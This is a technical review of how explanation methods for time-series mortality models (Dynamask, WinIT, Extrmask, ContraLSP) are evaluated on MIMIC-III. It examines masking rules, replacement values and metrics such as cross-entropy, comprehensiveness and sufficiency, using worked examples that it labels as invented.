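*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* mainly describes Dynamask's preservation mode, but according to its appendix, the masks for MIMIC-III came from the deletion mode. The mask size was fixed at $a=0.1$, and the averaging window extended 48 hours in each direction. Because the records are only 48 hours long, the window always covered the whole record, and the replacement value was the patient's own average for the feature, as in the masking test. The objection about local perturbations therefore doesn't apply to this experiment.

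### Tests with known answers

Before testing Dynamask on patient data, Crabbé and van der Schaar tried it on a "white box", a function they wrote themselves, so they knew which inputs affected the output. The inputs were random time series in which each value depends partly on the previous ones, and the output was the sum of the squares of a chosen subset of them. Only a few features mattered in one version, and only a few time steps in the other.

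Most of the methods had high precision: nearly all the inputs they marked as important did matter. Dynamask differed in having higher recall, the share of the important inputs that a method finds. But the recall measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. It rescales a method's scores to run from 0 to 1, computes recall at every possible threshold and takes the area under the resulting curve, which equals the average rescaled score of the important inputs.

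If two inputs matter and have the values 2 and 0.5, their squares add 4 and 0.25 to the output. Occlusion with zeros recovers these contributions exactly, and rescaling turns them into scores of 1 and about 0.06, which average 0.53. A mask that gives both inputs a score of 1 gets a perfect average of 1. Both methods rank the two inputs above all the irrelevant ones, and occlusion also correctly shows that the second contributed very little. The large gap in recall may therefore come more from Dynamask's nearly all-or-nothing scores than from finding inputs that the other methods missed.

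Crabbé and van der Schaar also measured the entropy of each set of scores, which is zero when every score is 0 or 1 and highest when every score is 0.5. Lower entropy makes an explanation easier to read, but Dynamask's size term directly lowers it, so Dynamask is almost guaranteed to do well on this measure.

On the simulated State data, Dynamask again did better than the alternatives, including FIT, although marking the relevant feature at every time step put FIT at a disadvantage.

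### Comparing the new prediction with the old one

For MIMIC-III, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a GRU with 200 hidden units on 31 features and ran the experiment three times. For each patient, they replaced each of the observations that a method ranked highest with the patient's 48-hour average for that feature, then ran the network again. They repeated this for several fractions of the patient's 1,488 observations. A tenth is about 149 observations.

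The Dynamask study compared the network's predictions before and after masking in two ways. *Accuracy after masking* is the share of patients whose predicted class, death or survival, stays the same. It is measured against the network's original prediction rather than the true outcome, so a network that was wrong about every patient would still score 1 with nothing masked. Lower accuracy after masking is supposed to mean a better explanation. The other measure is the cross-entropy between the original predicted class and the probabilities after masking, and higher is supposed to be better.

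In the earlier example with four patients, masking lowered a survivor's risk score by 20 points. That drop would now count in the explanation's favour.

Masking the observations Dynamask selected changed the predictions more than masking those selected by any other method, on both measures. This is a fair result for Dynamask as a search procedure. But its deletion mode searches for the observations that change the prediction most when replaced by the patient's average, and the test measures that same change. Dynamask had in effect optimised its selection for the test on each patient, while Integrated Gradients and FIT used other criteria, so its lead doesn't show that their selections were wrong.

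The replacement value could also put the other methods at a disadvantage. The 31 features probably include the four fixed characteristics, such as age, which together fill 192 observations. A 70-year-old's average age over two days is 70, so replacing these observations with their average changes nothing, however much the network relies on them. The same applies to a laboratory test done once and copied across the table. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros can rank age highly, perhaps correctly, and would then use up to 48 of its 149 places on replacements that have no effect. Dynamask would detect during fitting that masking age doesn't move the prediction.

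### Why accuracy stayed high

Even Dynamask changed the predicted class for only a small share of patients. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest this is because a time average rarely produces a *counterfactual* input, an altered version of the patient's data that the network would put in the other class.

This explanation is reasonable, because a patient who has been very ill for two days has the averages of a very ill patient. If lactate stayed at 5 throughout, its average is also 5, so a network that relied only on lactate would give exactly the same prediction after the entire row was masked. Replacing values with the patient's average mostly removes information about timing, such as a rise in the last few hours, and keeps the overall level. Later studies also replaced values with zeros, which removes the level too.

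But accuracy would stay high even with a much stronger replacement, because most patients survive and the network predicts survival for most of them. Suppose it predicts death for 50 of 1,000 patients. If an ideal explanation identifies exactly what led to those predictions, masking reverses all 50 and none of the other 950, so accuracy is 0.95. If a useless explanation leads masking to reverse none of them, accuracy is 1. Unless masking also turns predictions of survival into predictions of death, accuracy can only vary between 0.95 and 1.

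A score of 0.99 in this example could mean that masking reversed a fifth of the predicted deaths, or that it reversed none of them and changed the prediction from survival to death for ten other patients. Reporting the patients with predicted deaths separately would distinguish these cases and help show how much of the high accuracy comes from the time averages.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold, usually a risk of 50%. A fall from 51% to 49% changes the predicted class, but a fall from 45% to 5% doesn't. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), the paper that describes tint, notes that users can set their own threshold. A lower threshold would put more patients in the predicted-death group, which would at least widen the range of possible accuracy scores.

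### Cross-entropy does not start from zero

Cross-entropy can detect changes that leave the class the same. In the version that Crabbé and van der Schaar define for this test, each patient contributes

$$-\ln F_{\hat c}(\tilde x)$$

where $\hat c$ is the class that the network predicted before masking. If the network gave survival a probability of 95% and masking changes nothing, this is $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.051. It would be zero only if the network had been completely certain. The measure treats the original prediction as though it had been certain, so ordinary doubt counts as a difference between the predictions.

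The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients, each with an original probability of 95% for the predicted class. The last column is the average absolute change in that probability, the measure Leung and colleagues used.

| Effect of masking | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Every patient falls to 93% | 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Every patient rises to 97% | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
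| Ten patients fall to 5%, the rest stay at 95% | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.009 |

Masking evidence against the predicted class makes the network more confident, which lowers cross-entropy below its starting value. An explanation that correctly identifies such evidence therefore scores worse than one that identifies nothing. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out, a problem that a 2025 study addressed. Cross-entropy also gives disproportionate weight to large changes. Ten reversed predictions raise it more than a small change in the predictions for all 1,000 patients, even though the reversals produce an average change less than half as large.

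Cross-entropy would still not start at zero if it used the original probabilities in place of the predicted class. For an unchanged prediction of 95%, it would start at 0.199. Subtracting this starting value gives the KL divergence, which does start at zero. A study that reports cross-entropy could also include its value with nothing masked.

### Later results and the faults in the code

Crabbé and van der Schaar show their MIMIC-III results only as curves, so readers can't tell exactly how large Dynamask's lead was. Enguehard (2023) repeated the experiment and gave the first exact figures in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, which introduced Extrmask. When masked values were replaced with their averages over time, Dynamask had an accuracy of 0.990 and a cross-entropy of 0.097, close to the other existing methods. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally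 Sparse Perturbations* (2024) reports almost the same results for Dynamask after masking 20% of the data, with an accuracy of 0.990 ± 0.001 and a cross-entropy of 0.099 ± 0.005.

These effects are very small. Masking a fifth of the table changed the predicted class for about one patient in a hundred. If both studies used the predicted class to calculate cross-entropy, as the original did, a network that gave its predicted class a probability of about 91% for every patient would have a cross-entropy of 0.097 with nothing masked. Most of the reported cross-entropy could therefore have been present before masking.

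Enguehard attributes the differences from the original results to "a few issues" in the original Dynamask code, citing three entries in its public issue tracker, but doesn't describe the faults or estimate their effect. It is therefore unclear how much of Dynamask's original lead depended on them. Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, generally support Enguehard's core conclusions despite some discrepancies, but those conclusions mainly concern Extrmask.

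Differences in settings could also explain part of the change. When tint fits masks of several sizes, it keeps the size with the lowest total loss over all the patients being explained, while the original rule picks the smallest mask within a tolerance. In preservation mode, keeping more of the data usually makes it easier to reproduce a prediction, so tint's rule would tend to select larger masks. Someone who switched from the original code to tint could get a different ranking of observations even if neither program had a bug.

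## The 2023 WinIT study: choosing how many later values to mask

Most readings change slowly from one hour to the next. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is 92 at 10:00, it is probably close to 92 at 11:00, so a network can recover most of the information in a masked 10:00 reading from the 11:00 one. The two glucose columns caused the same problem, but here it affects every feature. Researchers therefore have to decide how many later hours to mask along with each reading.

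Leung and colleagues' explanation method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), accounts for this redundancy when scoring observations. They also compare three rules for masking later values and find that the choice of rule affects which methods appear to do well.

### How WinIT scores an observation

WinIT removes a feature from hour $a$ through hour $b$ and measures how far the network's prediction at hour $b$ moves. It then does the same starting from hour $a+1$. The difference is the credit that hour $a$ receives for the prediction at hour $b$:

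$$I(a,b)=i_a^b-i_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i_a^b$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of death and survival, which is twice the change in risk. When $b=a$, there is no second removal to subtract. The final score averages the credit over the next $N$ hourly predictions, or over however many remain:

$$I(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=a}^{a+n-1}I(a,b),\qquad n=\min(N,\,T-a+1)$$

The main experiments use $N=10$, so the importance score for a reading in hour 3 counts only its effect on the predictions from hour 3 to hour 12.

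Leung and colleagues illustrate the formula with a toy case in which one signal changes a later prediction. For example, a signal in hour 5 might raise the predicted risk in hour 8 by 40 percentage points. The table includes only the change in risk.

| Hour scored | Change when removal starts in this hour | Change when it starts an hour later | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
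| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FIT would give hour 5 nothing. On the simulated series with the delayed spike, where FIT scored 0.002, WinIT scored 0.996.

WinIT removes a feature by replacing its values with forecasts from a small recurrent network, trained separately for each feature. Leung and colleagues needed about 36 hours to train these networks for MIMIC-III. Because the other features keep their real values, WinIT avoids one of FIT's errors, which is to rate heart rate as important because it rises with lactate, even if the mortality model doesn't use heart rate. Like occlusion, WinIT still handles duplicate features poorly, such as the two glucose values.

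The forecasts also affect which hour gets the credit. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 120 up to hour 40 and 90 from hour 41 onwards, and the network computes

risk in percent = 10 + 0.5 × (120 − latest systolic pressure)

The risk after hour 48 is 25%. Suppose also that the generator repeats the last pressure it received. Removing hour 48 alone replaces 90 with 90, so the risk stays the same. Removing hours 41 to 48 replaces them all with 120, and the risk falls to 10%. For the final prediction, WinIT gives all the credit to hour 41, even though the formula uses only the value in hour 48. Integrated Gradients would give all the credit to hour 48. Both answers are reasonable, since the new information arrived in hour 41 and the network takes it from hour 48.

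This ambiguity also bears on a complaint in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, which found that FIT's scores jump from hour to hour, which doesn't fit the smooth trends of intensive-care data. Scores don't have to be smooth just because the readings are, since a method that is meant to detect new information should give a high score to hour 41 and low scores to the almost identical hours after it.

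### The three masking rules

The first rule, which Leung and colleagues call END and attribute to *What went wrong and when?*, replaces the flagged observation and every later value of that feature with the reading from just before the flagged hour.

The number of values that END masks depends heavily on the flagged hour. Flagging hour 3 masks 46 values, while flagging hour 47 masks two. The difference can be even larger across all 28 of a patient's features. If an explanation uses its 50 places to flag hours 47 and 48 of 25 features, END masks 50 observations. If it flags hour 2 of every feature, it uses only 28 places, but END masks 1,316 of the 1,344 observations and leaves the network with only the first hour.

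The second rule, STD, stops masking once the feature has moved more than one standard deviation from the flagged reading. If the standard deviation of systolic pressure is 20, STD and END produce quite different masks for the patient whose pressure fell in hour 41.

| Flagged hour | Values masked by END | Fall in risk under END | Values masked by STD | Fall in risk under STD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
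| 3 | 46 | 15 points | 38 | 0 |
| 41 | 8 | 15 points | 8 | 15 points |
| 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under END, flagging hour 3 scores as well as flagging hour 41, because END also masks the fall in pressure 38 hours later. STD corrects this by ending the mask at hour 40. Under either rule, an explanation does not score higher for flagging hour 48, even though the formula uses only that hour's value for its final prediction.

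STD still masks more values after an early flag if the feature is stable. A feature that never moves by a standard deviation is masked to the end, as under END. STD can also create sudden changes. Suppose pressure falls by 5 every hour, from 120 in hour 2 to 90 in hour 8, and an explanation flags hour 3. If STD carries the previous reading forward as END does, the network receives 120 until hour 7 and then 90 in hour 8. The gradual decline becomes a drop of 30 in one hour, which could raise the predicted risk of death if the network responds to sudden changes.

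The third rule, STD-BAL, also fixes the total number of masked values. It works down an explanation's ranking, applying STD to each observation until it reaches the total. This removes the advantage of masking more data but may introduce the opposite bias. With a total of 100, an explanation that flags stable features in hour 3 uses 46 values on each, so it covers two features and part of a third. An explanation that flags hour 47 can cover all 28 features with 56 values, leaving 44. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that equal totals may introduce bias because they mask less of the information spread over many hours.

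### Results on MIMIC-III

Leung and colleagues explained a one-layer GRU with an AUROC of 0.81. Their main results use END. The methods they compared include GradSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Method | AUROC drop, top 5% | AUROC drop, top 50 | Average change in prediction, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.098 ± 0.008 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.079 ± 0.004 |
| Dynamask | 0.068 ± 0.004 | 0.082 ± 0.007 | 0.076 ± 0.004 |
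| FIT | 0.066 ± 0.007 | 0.073 ± 0.007 | 0.070 ± 0.003 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.066 ± 0.007 | 0.060 ± 0.003 |
| GradSHAP | 0.022 ± 0.004 | 0.021 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |

WinIT clearly leads in the top-5% test. In the top-50 test, its AUROC drop is 0.017 larger than Dynamask's, but the predictions change by almost the same amount for both methods. The observations WinIT selected seem to have mattered more for ranking patients by risk, without having much more influence on the network's output.

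WinIT also has an advantage in this study, similar to the one Dynamask had in its own, because WinIT computes its scores by removing a feature from one hour onwards and END masks a feature from one hour onwards. Dynamask may have been at a disadvantage, because many of its scores are nearly tied at 0 or 1, which makes its top 50 partly arbitrary. On the simulated State data, Dynamask's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.278 or 0.038, depending on whether the calculation interpolated between the few distinct scores. WinIT's was 0.260 either way.

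Test conditions can substantially change the measured drops. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (Rooke, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the study, reported top-50 drops of 0.188 for WinIT and 0.138 for FIT, compared with 0.099 and 0.073 in the final version. WinIT's formula changed between the two versions, but FIT's did not, so a different explanation method can't account for FIT's lower result. FIT's workshop result is close to its original 0.133, which came from patients with large changes in risk, so the workshop study may have selected patients the same way.

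Under STD, WinIT's drops shrink to 0.078 ± 0.008 in the top-5% test and 0.076 ± 0.006 in the top-50 test, so stopping the masking earlier removes about a fifth to a quarter of the effect seen under END. In the top-50 test, WinIT ranks first under all three rules. Below it, the gradient methods rank behind feature occlusion, augmented occlusion and FIT under END, but ahead of them under STD and STD-BAL. Leung and colleagues give these comparisons only as charts, so the exact gaps are not available.

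The overall pattern was similar with a three-layer GRU, a convolutional network and an LSTM (long short-term memory network, which is similar to the GRU). WinIT's lead is therefore probably not limited to one network, although all these comparisons used the same three masking rules.

### Why gradient methods favour recent hours

Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and DeepLIFT mostly flag the last few hours, where END has little left to mask. Feature occlusion and augmented occlusion tend to flag earlier hours, while WinIT and Dynamask spread their selections more evenly. Leung and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients cause the difference. The sensitivity of the final output to a reading in hour $t$ is a product with one factor for every later update of the network's summary:

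$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

If each hourly update preserved 90% of the sensitivity, 35% would remain after ten hours and less than 1% after the 45 updates between hour 3 and hour 48.

This could be a fault in the explanation, or it could correctly show that the network has forgotten the early hours. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) provide evidence of both in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained LSTMs on simulated 100-step series in which one stretch carried a signal and the rest was noise. They then measured how closely plain gradient scores overlapped with the true location of the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

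| Location of the signal | Network's accuracy | Overlap of gradient scores with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Last 30 steps | 100% | 0.019 |

When the signal came early, the network did little better than guessing, so it had not learned to use the signal and an explanation should leave it out. The network was almost always correct when the signal came in the middle, so it must have used the signal there, but the gradient scores still missed it. The overlap measure is strict, since even the modified network that Ismail and colleagues proposed reached only 0.124, but the middle case is good evidence that gradients can miss information the network relies on.

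The bias also depends on how the network was trained. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated this kind of experiment and found the same bias toward late steps in an ordinary LSTM. With a different training procedure, gradient scores identified the informative features wherever they occurred.

Some of the gradient methods' preference for recent hours may therefore be correct for the mortality GRU, especially if late hours dominate its predictions, as later masking experiments suggest. END would then penalise these methods for being faithful to the network. Their poor results under END could reflect either this penalty or a failure to detect important early readings.

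### Whether any masking rule is neutral

Leung and colleagues recommend reporting results under several masking rules. This is a clear improvement on using END alone, because the ranking of gradient methods against occlusion depends on the rule, and a single table would have hidden that. It would also help to include a baseline that flags hour 2 of every feature without using the network. If that baseline did well under END, a large AUROC drop would be much less impressive.

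But WinIT's success under three rules is weaker support than success in three independent tests would be, because all three rules mask forwards in time and STD-BAL is STD with a fixed total. If they all carry the previous reading forward, none can detect the importance of a value that hasn't changed since the hour before the flag.

Other replacements have different limitations. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), a survey, describes reversing a stretch of readings or replacing it with its own average. Reversal keeps every value, so it can't show that a network relies on a feature's general level. Averaging a stretch in which pressure stays at 90 changes nothing.

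*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) objects that inserting a constant into a correlated series creates unnatural jumps, so the prediction may change because the input is unrealistic. Its method replaces masked values with forecasts from recent history, and each forecast can use earlier replacements. This should produce more realistic inputs, but a good forecast also restores any information about the masked value that earlier readings contained. For the patient whose pressure had been 90 since hour 41, the method would probably replace the value in hour 48 with one close to 90.

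Setting values to zero one at a time favours the opposite kind of explanation. In 2025, Jang and colleagues did this for the 50 highest-ranked observations and added up the changes in prediction. Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 and WinIT only 0.020. Jang and colleagues changed both the replacement value and the number of later readings masked, so we can't tell from this comparison which change reversed the order of the methods. The blood-pressure example suggests that both matter. In standardised data, zero is the average pressure. Setting only hour 48 to zero would usually change the final risk, while setting only hour 41 to zero would leave it at 25%.

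## The Extrmask and ContraLSP studies: masking with averages or zeros

Any fixed replacement value has drawbacks. A patient's own average can hide too little information, and a zero may look nothing like the patient's real data. Extrmask, which Enguehard introduced in 2023, therefore learns the replacement values together with the mask. ContraLSP (Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations), introduced in 2024, is also designed to make each patient's replacements resemble a different group of patients.

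Both studies still used fixed replacements to test the finished explanations, first each patient's average over time and then zeros. The new methods performed best with both, but their lead was several times larger with zeros. This difference matters because both methods push their own replacement values towards zero during fitting.

### How Extrmask learns its replacements

Extrmask mixes original and replacement values as Dynamask does, but a second neural network produces the replacements:

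$$\tilde x_{t,d}=m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d}+(1-m_{t,d})\,r_{t,d}(x)$$

The replacement network $r$ is a GRU that reads the patient's table both forwards and backwards, so the replacement for hour 10 can depend on what happened in hour 40. Extrmask fits $m$ and $r$ together by minimising

$$L=L_e+\lambda_1\sum_{t,d}|m_{t,d}|+\lambda_2\sum_{t,d}|r_{t,d}(x)|$$

The error term $L_e$ keeps the mortality network's new prediction close to its original one. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes every observation that the mask keeps, which limits the explanation to a small part of the table. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes replacement values that differ from zero. Without it, Extrmask could set the whole mask to zero and have $r$ return an exact copy of the patient's data, which would reproduce the original prediction without identifying any important observations.

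Copying can still give a lower loss than marking for some observations. Suppose both weights are 1 and the mortality network relies on a lactate value 2 standard deviations above average. Keeping the value in the mask adds 1 to the loss and copying it adds 2, so Extrmask marks it as important. Copying a value half a standard deviation above average adds only 0.5, so Extrmask may leave it unmarked even if the mortality network relies on it just as much. Extrmask is therefore more likely to mark readings that are far from average.

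In their reproduction study, Fan and colleagues also tested whether Extrmask produces out-of-distribution inputs. They found no such problem, but checked only one simulated dataset. They broadly supported the original study, including Enguehard's claim that Extrmask works better when it preserves a prediction than when it searches for a mask that changes it.

A single fitted mask does not show how certain its scores are. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, address this for critical-care data by repeatedly sampling masks with parts of the network randomly switched off. Users can then prioritize observations whose scores are high and vary little across samples. A stable score could still be wrong if all the samples share a bias toward extreme readings.

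### What ContraLSP adds

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed ContraLSP, worry that learned replacements may stay too close to the original values and so still contain the information that masking is supposed to hide. To prevent this, they use *contrastive learning*, which trains a network by comparing examples that should be close together with examples that should be far apart.

ContraLSP divides the patients' replacement tables into two clusters. It compares each table with 50 similar ones from its own cluster and 50 random ones from the other, then adjusts the replacement network to reduce

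$$\max(0,\;D_{\text{other}}-D_{\text{own}}-b)+\sum_{t,d}|r_{t,d}(x)|$$

$D_{\text{other}}$ and $D_{\text{own}}$ are the average distances to the two groups, and $b$ is 1. The aim is to make a patient's replacements look like those of the opposite cluster. The paper describes $b$ as a margin by which the other cluster should be closer. But with the minus sign as printed, the first term is zero even when the other cluster is up to 1 further away, so the requirement is weaker than described.

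The clusters also don't depend on the patients' outcomes or the network's predictions. They might group patients by how sick they are, or just as easily by which laboratory tests their doctors ordered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replacements learned without labels may not be strong enough to act as counterfactuals.

ContraLSP's second addition is a set of *sparse gates*, which push mask entries towards 0 or 1. During fitting, each entry is

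$$m_{t,d}=\min\big(1,\max(0,\mu'_{t,d}+\epsilon_{t,d})\big)$$

where $\mu'$ is a learned value and $\epsilon$ is random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for MIMIC-III. The penalty is the probability that the gate is open at all, meaning that $m$ is above zero. A gate with $\mu'=0.5$ is open 84% of the time, and one with $\mu'=1$ is open 98% of the time. A half-open gate therefore costs nearly as much as a fully open one, whereas Extrmask would charge half as much for it. A small extra network for each feature, the *trend function*, uses the feature's course over time to set how sharply its gates switch.

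On simulated data, the contrastive part seems to contribute little. On the State data, removing it lowered the precision measure from 0.90 to 0.88, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the trend function lowered precision to 0.77. On Switch-Feature, precision fell from 0.98 to 0.97 without the contrastive part and to 0.92 without the trend function.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

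Both studies report accuracy after masking and cross-entropy, along with two measures from language research. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each answer, proposed them to test whether a model really relies on the passages it gives as reasons. If $c$ is the class that the network originally predicted, then for one patient

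$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F_c(x)-F_c(x\text{ with the top observations masked})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=F_c(x)-F_c(x\text{ with everything else masked})$$

Researchers average each measure over all patients. Higher comprehensiveness counts as better because removing the important evidence should make the network less confident. Lower sufficiency counts as better because the important evidence alone should be enough for the prediction.

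The invented patient with a 45% risk of death shows how the signs work. The formula predicts survival for this patient, with a probability of 55%, and the last lactate value matters most. Replacing that value with the patient's average lowers the risk of death to 29%. Keeping it and replacing all the other values with their averages lowers the risk to 37%. In the second row of the table, the formula's constant is 20 points higher, so the formula predicts death.

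| Predicted class | Original probability of that class | Lactate masked | Only lactate kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Death | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Lactate has exactly the same effect in both formulas, and ranking it first is correct in both. But comprehensiveness penalizes this ranking when the formula predicts survival and rewards it when the formula predicts death, while sufficiency does the opposite. The measures suit explanations that list the evidence *for* a prediction, like the passages in ERASER, but not explanations that rank observations by importance regardless of direction, because the most important observation may well point towards death even when the network predicts survival.

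A negative sufficiency means that the network is more confident in its prediction with only the top observations than with the full record. Because lower counts as better, a negative value scores very well even though the prediction has changed. *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups* (2024) avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the difference, which would give 0.08 in both rows.

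Poor explanations can also produce negative values. DeYoung and colleagues tested random rankings for reference, and their sufficiency averaged −0.026 on a dataset of clinical-trial articles and 0.330 on film reviews, so what counts as a good score depends heavily on the data and the model. Random rankings would be an equally useful reference for the mortality task, for which *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) still reports both measures.

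### Results with 20% of the observations masked

With 31 features, 20% of a patient's table is about 298 observations. When Enguehard replaced them with averages over time, accuracy was 0.981 for Extrmask and between 0.987 and 0.996 for the other methods. With zeros, it was 0.943 for Extrmask and between 0.968 and 0.983 for the others. Extrmask therefore led the next-best method by 0.006 with averages and 0.025 with zeros. In a test set of 4,600 patients, about a fifth of the FIT cohort, those leads would be 28 and 115 extra changed predictions.

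Liu and colleagues repeated both tests with ContraLSP included. These are their results for a selection of methods, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, averages | Cross-entropy, averages | Accuracy, zeros | Cross-entropy, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 0.096 ± 0.005 | 0.971 ± 0.004 | 0.122 ± 0.006 |
| GradSHAP | 0.987 ± 0.003 | 0.095 ± 0.005 | 0.968 ± 0.005 | 0.128 ± 0.015 |
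| Dynamask | 0.990 ± 0.001 | 0.099 ± 0.005 | 0.976 ± 0.004 | 0.114 ± 0.007 |
| Extrmask | 0.982 ± 0.003 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.943 ± 0.007 | 0.318 ± 0.051 |
| ContraLSP | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.127 ± 0.007 | 0.928 ± 0.020 | 0.357 ± 0.044 |

ContraLSP beat Extrmask on seven of eight measures, but several of the gaps are small. The accuracy difference of 0.002 when masking with averages is no larger than the variation between runs, and the difference when masking with zeros is smaller than ContraLSP's standard deviation. Both methods scored much better than the others on cross-entropy with zeros, but Jang and colleagues later overturned that ranking with a different test.

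The choice of settings also favoured ContraLSP. Liu and colleagues tried 25 combinations of its two main penalty weights and scored them by accuracy and cross-entropy with 20% of the data masked, the same test they used for the comparison. The results for the combination they chose match ContraLSP's entries in the main table exactly, including the standard deviations, so they probably tuned and tested it on the same patients. They left the other methods at the settings supplied with their code. With a gate penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.005, ContraLSP's accuracy was between 0.989 and 0.994, no better than Integrated Gradients'.

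This search also gives a rough estimate of the cross-entropy an uninformative explanation would get. At the heaviest gate penalty, ContraLSP probably closed almost every gate, which would make its ranking nearly arbitrary. Its cross-entropy was then about 0.087, and the 0.096 for Integrated Gradients is only slightly higher.

The other two measures show a clearer gap. The figures here are in percentage points.

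| Method | Comprehensiveness, averages | Sufficiency, averages | Comprehensiveness, zeros | Sufficiency, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| FIT | 0.38 | −0.14 | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Dynamask | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.42 |
| Extrmask | 1.54 | −1.16 | 10.85 | −6.94 |
| ContraLSP | 2.39 | −1.79 | 17.44 | −6.64 |

Masking ContraLSP's top observations with zeros lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 17.4 points and changed the predicted class for 7.2% of patients. Even if the probability had fallen from 100% to zero for each of those patients, they would account for only 7.2 of the 17.4 points, so it must have fallen by an average of at least 11 points for the patients whose predicted class stayed the same.

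The network presumably predicted that most of these patients would survive, and ContraLSP seems to have chosen observations that supported that prediction. Integrated Gradients had a small negative comprehensiveness, possibly because it ranked more of the evidence for death near the top, as in the lactate example. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from whether they choose evidence for survival or for death, rather than from how well they identify what the network uses.

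Extrmask's sufficiency with zeros is the best in the table at −6.94, which means that keeping only its top observations moved the predicted probability an average of 6.94 points towards certainty. An explanation that preserved every prediction exactly would score zero and rank well below Extrmask. If Liu and colleagues had used absolute differences, Extrmask would have scored at least 6.94, a fairly large error.

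### Why zeros change more predictions

Masking with zeros changed more predictions than masking with averages for every method. The share of patients whose predicted class changed rose from 1.2% with averages to 2.9% with zeros for Integrated Gradients, and from 2.0% to 7.2% for ContraLSP. A patient's own average preserves a feature's overall level, while a zero in standardised data replaces it with the average patient's. If a patient's systolic pressure stays at 90 for two days, replacing it with its average leaves the input unchanged, so pressure appears irrelevant however much the network relies on it. Replacing it with zero can show that it is important.

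The same thing happens with images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered image segments with either one fixed colour or each segment's own average colour, and the average colour hid less from the classifier. The difference grew as the segments became smaller and more uniform. Hourly readings from a stable patient are also very uniform, so replacing them with their average over time removes little information.

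But zeros aren't neutral either. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested replacement values on four single-feature datasets, mostly of sensor readings. They found that masking often worked well for some classes and poorly for others, and that the most effective replacement values tended to show the largest differences between classes. They suggest that a network can learn to associate a value such as zero with one class. Replacing a reading with that value then strengthens the prediction of that class, even if the explanation correctly identified the reading as important.

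Most intensive-care patients survive, so the network probably associates the average patient with survival. Masking with zeros should then be good at reversing predicted deaths but worse at testing predictions of survival. Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from an explanation's average score when its scores differ between classes. If an explanation scored 1 for one class and 0 for the other, its average of 0.5 would become 0.

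The average values may also be unusual for a real patient, because tint's version of the data records a laboratory test that nobody ordered as zero. If 40% of patients had no albumin test and the others averaged 3.0 grams per decilitre, the overall average would be 1.8, which is dangerously low for a real person. After standardisation, masking albumin with a zero would give the network that value. This could help explain why masking with zeros made the network less confident in predictions of survival.

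Liu and colleagues measured how far several kinds of replacement values were from the original data, but only on simulated series. Zeros were closer to the data than averages were, and the replacements learned by Extrmask were closest. However, the simulated series fluctuate around zero, so zero is a natural value for them, but not for a patient whose pressure has been low for two days. In that patient's record, scattered zeros would look like sudden recoveries and relapses.

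### When fitting and testing both use zeros

Extrmask searches for the observations it must keep when it replaces the others with values close to zero. The sufficiency test with zeros keeps the top observations and sets the rest to exactly zero, which nearly repeats the condition under which Extrmask chose its mask. The tests that mask the top observations match that condition less directly, but they still favour a method that has already learned where zeros affect the prediction. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference has some of the same advantage, though it doesn't search for a set of observations that passes the test.

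An ablation, which removes one part of a method, shows how much of the lead could come from this match. Enguehard fixed all of Extrmask's replacement values at zero and learned only the mask. With zeros in the test, this version had an accuracy of 0.951, compared with 0.943 for the full method and 0.968 for the best of the others. A mask fitted with zeros therefore achieved about two thirds of Extrmask's lead. With averages in the test, both versions had an accuracy of 0.981, so learning the replacements made no measurable difference.

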